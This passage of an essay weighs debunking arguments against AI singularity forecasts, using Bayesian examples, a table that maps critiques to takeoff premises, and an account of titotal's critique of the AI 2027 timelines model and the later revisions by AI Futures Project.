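*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that is true, a critic would still have to find fault with the reasons Marx gave. Similarly, the resemblance between Kurzweil's hopes and the Book of Revelation doesn't show that there will be no singularity. Geraci, who made the comparison in most detail, didn't draw that conclusion.

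### Debunking arguments

A belief's origins can still matter to whether anyone should hold it. If a man chose his opinion on a subject by tossing a coin, he has no reason to keep it once he remembers the coin. Kahane gives the general form of a debunking argument:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to whether the claim is true.
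3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

One of Kahane's examples is a mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so if he did the opposite. We can't learn anything about the son from her praise, but he may still deserve it. Kahane calls a debunking argument "purely negative" because it can take away a person's justification for a claim but can't show that the claim is false.

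The first step is hard to establish because everyone's beliefs have some causes that are unrelated to the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but this doesn't count against relativity. The critic has to show that the off-track process produced the belief without help from a more reliable one. If a man becomes interested in AI because he is afraid of dying, and then finds good evidence about how fast it is improving, his belief is justified even though fear led him to the subject.

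The fear-of-death account might meet this standard for a reader who accepts uploading because it is comforting and has never looked at the evidence, but it doesn't for someone who has estimated *r*, the returns to research in the takeoff models, from published data. Kahane observes that debunking is most effective where people have no further reasons to give and have to rely on intuition. He is writing about ethics, but AI modellers also have to rely on intuition whenever they must choose a number that no data can settle.

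### What an endorsement is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a successful debunking argument should change confidence in a forecast. Suppose someone gives a singularity forecast a 10 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9), then learns that a community of AI researchers endorses it. To find the new odds, she multiplies the old odds by the probability that the community would endorse the forecast if it were true, divided by the probability that it would endorse the forecast if it were false.

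- If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, she multiplies by 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.
- If they are 0.9 and 0.8, because the community would probably believe the forecast anyway, she multiplies by 1.125. The odds become 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent.

A critic who shows that the community belongs in the second case removes almost all the value of its endorsement. If the two probabilities were equal, she would be back at 10 per cent, not at zero. If part of that 10 per cent came from the same community, she should lower it too, but only to what her other evidence supports.

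Now suppose she also has an independent measurement that is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. This brings her to about 27 per cent with the weak endorsement and 25 per cent without any endorsement, so the critic has hardly changed her view.

Counting believers can also mislead her. If two communities' endorsements each independently tripled the odds, her estimate would rise from 10 per cent to 50. If one community had simply copied the other, it should rise only to 25. A community that nearly always endorses such forecasts provides useful evidence when it declines to. If it endorses true forecasts with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.8, a refusal would lower her estimate from 10 per cent to about 5.

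### Which premises the critiques reach

The table matches the main critiques to the premises of the takeoff arguments.

| Critique | Premise it bears on | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity hopes descend from apocalyptic religion | None | Widespread agreement is weaker evidence |
| Believers are afraid of death | None | Dates for uploading and longer lives deserve the most suspicion |
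| Funding and careers sustain the forecast | None directly | Outsiders should check numbers that insiders chose |
| Earlier forecasters got their dates wrong | When people will build human-level AI | The range of dates should be wider |
| Belief in the singularity is fideism | That people can build human-level AI | Nobody should be certain of it |
| An early success may not be a first step | That present methods lead to AI that can do AI research | The feedback loop may never start |
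| Uploading presumes a mastery we lack | That brain emulation will lead to human-level AI | One route is slower, but machine learning is unaffected |
| Thought can't replace experiments | That many more AI researchers would greatly speed up research | Takeoff is slower, above all outside software |
| Good ideas get harder to find | That *r* stays above 1 | The loop may fizzle out |
| A possibility isn't yet a demand | None | The forecast stands, but drastic policies need better support |

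Only the critiques about experiments and ideas, which Kelly and Thorstad make, bear directly on how the loop behaves once it has started. Even if scholars of religion are right about the believers they have studied, their findings don't affect the value of *r*.

The speed of takeoff is also largely independent of the hope of salvation. Even if *r* were below 1, a preacher could promise that slow progress would end disease and death by 2200, much as postmillennial Christians expected people to build God's kingdom gradually. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden describes, accepts that change accelerates and that superintelligence may come. But in his grand story of cosmic evolution, superintelligence is one more step, no more important than earlier ones, and not a sudden break.

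A fast takeoff, however, wouldn't make anyone immortal by itself. In the earlier example with an *r* of 2, software improves a thousandfold in about twenty months while running on the same chips. Longer life and uploading would still require experiments on living bodies and brains.

*Future of AI 5*, a 2016 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, shows how easily a critic can conflate the takeoff forecast with the promise of salvation. Lawrence describes "Singularism" as a faith with prophets, a day of judgement, a heaven of uploaded minds and a hell of killer robots. He objects that this faith distracts people from practical problems such as privacy. He cites DeepMind, which arranged access to the records of 1.6 million British hospital patients with a group of clinicians who hadn't consulted the patients. That is a good reason to pay more attention to data, but it has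 no bearing on whether machines that design machines would improve at an increasing rate.

The models can also help critics test whether a person's belief works like a faith. A researcher could ask believers what they would expect if *r* turned out to be 0.6 instead of 1.2. Those who rely on the model should become less confident of an explosion, so anyone who remains just as sure of living to see a transformed world is getting that confidence from somewhere else.

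### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

Suspicion is most useful where modellers choose numbers by judgement, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027* is the best-documented case. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team chose what seemed most likely on the large questions and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the goals the AIs have in the story. None of the authors had a median forecast of 2027 for superintelligence. But almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and many took the graphs and appendices as the evidence for the story.

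In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model's roughly 300 lines of code. It looks at how the model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler version of the model uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a given success rate. The horizon starts at 15 minutes for an 80 per cent success rate and doubles after four and a half months.

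Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each gave about 40 per cent probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, they add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

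This curve also makes disagreements between the forecasters less visible in their dates. Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years. With steady doublings, this difference would put their dates about 28 months apart, but on the accelerating curve they are only about eight months apart before any further adjustments.

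A takeoff model with *r* above 1 has the same mathematical form, but its acceleration comes from AI doing research. The *AI 2027* forecasters assumed the 10 per cent and then added the effect of AI research, so even the curve they called exponential was faster than exponential. titotal ran the equations backwards and found that they implied AI progress was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent.

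The authors preferred a more elaborate version, whose write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. But titotal found that the code never used the curve. The forecasters had instead entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80 per cent range. titotal at first accused them of leaving those dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologized.

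To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's measurements if allowed to explain away some of the points. The curves predicted a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, except for one that never reached that level. Two of the formulas, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

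### The reply and the revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve because titotal had shown that it counted against such a curve, if it was valid at all. They also agreed that a graph they had publicized didn't represent the model's typical results. But they kept their position on the main question, arguing that forecasters have to estimate important influences even without data and that theirs was still the least bad model available. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

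Outsiders divided along similar lines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought it sometimes went too far in demanding that every curve match past data. The blog post *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended using imperfect models. Its author had already experimented with the code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero.

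The defence of imperfect models is partly reasonable, since a person who refuses to use one will rely on a vaguer model in her head. But the best available forecast may still not be a good one. The most important number was a guess, and readers who saw a simulation could easily think it came from the data.

Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In December the group replaced the model altogether. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, and the group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. It broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

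- Smaller effects from AI that helps with research before coding is fully automated accounted for two years. A bug explained part of this.
- Slower expected growth in computing power and staff accounted for one year.
- Computing power for experiments, which the old model had left out, accounted for one year.
- New estimates of other numbers, mostly about time horizons, accounted for one year.

The most revealing mistake is part of the first item. The old model assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and its authors hadn't noticed. Sceptics such as Thorstad had treated this as the central issue for years. *AI 2027* reportedly had hundreds of reviewers, though some saw only parts of it, and it isn't clear how many looked at the code. Having many reviewers is a poor safeguard if they share the authors' assumptions or check only the story.

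All four changes made the date later. This is only weak evidence that the original errors were biased towards the answer the authors already believed, because the group compiled the list to explain a later date. Even before the changes, Lifland also thought the old model's date was too early. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he gave 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

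Several newspapers reported the new model as a postponement of doomsday. AI Futures Project replied that the newspapers had made the change look larger by comparing two different statistics, the old most likely year and a new median. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### Small communities and self-selected experts

Kahane mentions an example of self-selection from philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and most philosophers think the thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become professional philosophers. The agreement among professionals is therefore partly a result of who stayed in the field. Surveys of people who attend AI conferences or work at AI companies have the same weakness.

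In 2021 Lifland expected transformative AI around 2060, and he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected it soon. His median moved to 2035 in mid-2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. He was right to change his forecast if those people told him something new, but if he only became used to the idea, their agreement was no better as evidence than the second, copied endorsement in the example.

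By August 2026 the group had found other ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the amount of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches about 20. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

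The estimates of current uplift may be biased in opposite directions. Anthropic employees surveyed by the company estimated it at about 4 on average, which the group suspects is an exaggeration. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, automated coding would arrive in about 13 months from a starting uplift of 4 and about 33 months from 1.2.

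If employees always overstated the excess by the same proportion, their bias would affect the starting point but not the doubling time. To discount the reported growth, a critic therefore has to argue that employees exaggerate more than they used to. That could be true if enthusiasm inside the company has grown, and a researcher could test it by timing programmers on the same kinds of task every few months.

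Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him almost the same date. He considered the three methods independent, but he chose the numbers for all of them. He had also lengthened the doubling time for uplift, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and says it tried not to look at the results while choosing its numbers. The agreement would be more convincing if three teams each worked out one method without seeing the others' estimates.

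Short-range forecasts offer another check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. The two beliefs don't have to go together, since someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks reveal little about general ability. Because benchmark forecasts can be scored within a year, anyone can check whether the people with the shortest timelines are consistently too optimistic, without guessing at their motives.

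### Failed apocalypses or technological transitions

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. People who call the singularity a faith put it in the same class as predictions of the end of the world, which have all failed. Eden concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology, which suggests a class that includes engines, nuclear weapons and computers.

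The choice can make a large difference. Suppose 200 predicted apocalypses have all failed to arrive. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next prediction a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent. Suppose instead that one in ten promised technological revolutions has arrived roughly on time, which gives the next one a chance of 10 per cent. Evidence that is twenty times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false should then raise the first estimate to about 9 per cent and the second to about 69 per cent.

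Both classes can be misleading. Every prediction of human extinction that we can check must have failed, because nobody would be left to record a success. Failed predictions of a visible paradise still count as evidence, because people would have noticed if one had come true. The technological class is misleading if it contains only inventions that worked. It should also include failures such as the philosopher's stone and confidently promised technologies that investors have since forgotten.

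Srinivasan finds a closely related difficulty in debunking arguments. A critic might tell her that she holds feminist beliefs only because of her education, and that this is an unreliable way to form beliefs. She would answer that she formed them by reflecting on women's experiences. Srinivasan doubts that anyone can choose between these descriptions without already having a view about whether the beliefs are justified. Similarly, a critic may say that Kokotajlo believes what his community believes, while Kokotajlo would say that he extrapolates measured trends.

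AI forecasts can partly avoid this problem because some of the methods have track records on questions that have since been resolved. A forecaster can also break the prediction into parts and choose a reference class for each. Growth in computing power belongs with other industrial trends. Machines that speed up research have some precedent in computers and laboratory instruments. The claim that the universe will wake up has no successful precedents, and it seems fair to class it with religious prophecies.

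Even a sensible reference class may not settle much. AI Futures Project calculates that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing about fourfold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but thinks AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. A sceptic will reply that promoters always claim an exception. Evidence that AI can take over the work that currently limits its own progress would justify the claim, and the takeoff models are an attempt to assess whether it can.

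### The same tests for disbelief

Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides. If belief in the singularity relieves the fear of death, disbelief may relieve the fear of being replaced or killed by machines. An academic who takes the subject seriously risks looking foolish, and a professional whose status depends on rare skills has a motive to think that no machine will acquire them. If, for example, such people would dismiss 80 per cent of false forecasts and 70 per cent of true ones, their dismissal of a forecast should lower its estimated probability of being true from 10 per cent only to about 9.

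Suspicion of believers can also lead to mistakes. In 2021 Lifland reasonably discounted the views of people in AI safety, but in 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, and he shortened his median timeline by ten years. The field may well have attracted people who expected AI soon, but some of them had also noticed something he had missed.

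A sceptic who rejects every belief that a community has shaped will have trouble keeping any of his own. Srinivasan develops this objection in *The Archimedean Urge* (2015) and applies it to theories of knowledge, which also depend on where the philosophers who hold them studied. To avoid the problem, a critic has to show that something specific made the singularity community's judgement unreliable, as titotal did by finding particular faults in the code.

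titotal's own views need the same scrutiny. The critique suggests that its demand for evidence may come from being "a physicist, not a Rationalist", which is also membership of a community with its own habits. It then says that titotal is confident a "software-only singularity" won't work. The six curves can't support this, since titotal drew them to show how little the data decide. Anyone confident that software alone can't produce an explosion is making a claim about *r*, and has to defend a value for it just as Davidson and Houlden do.
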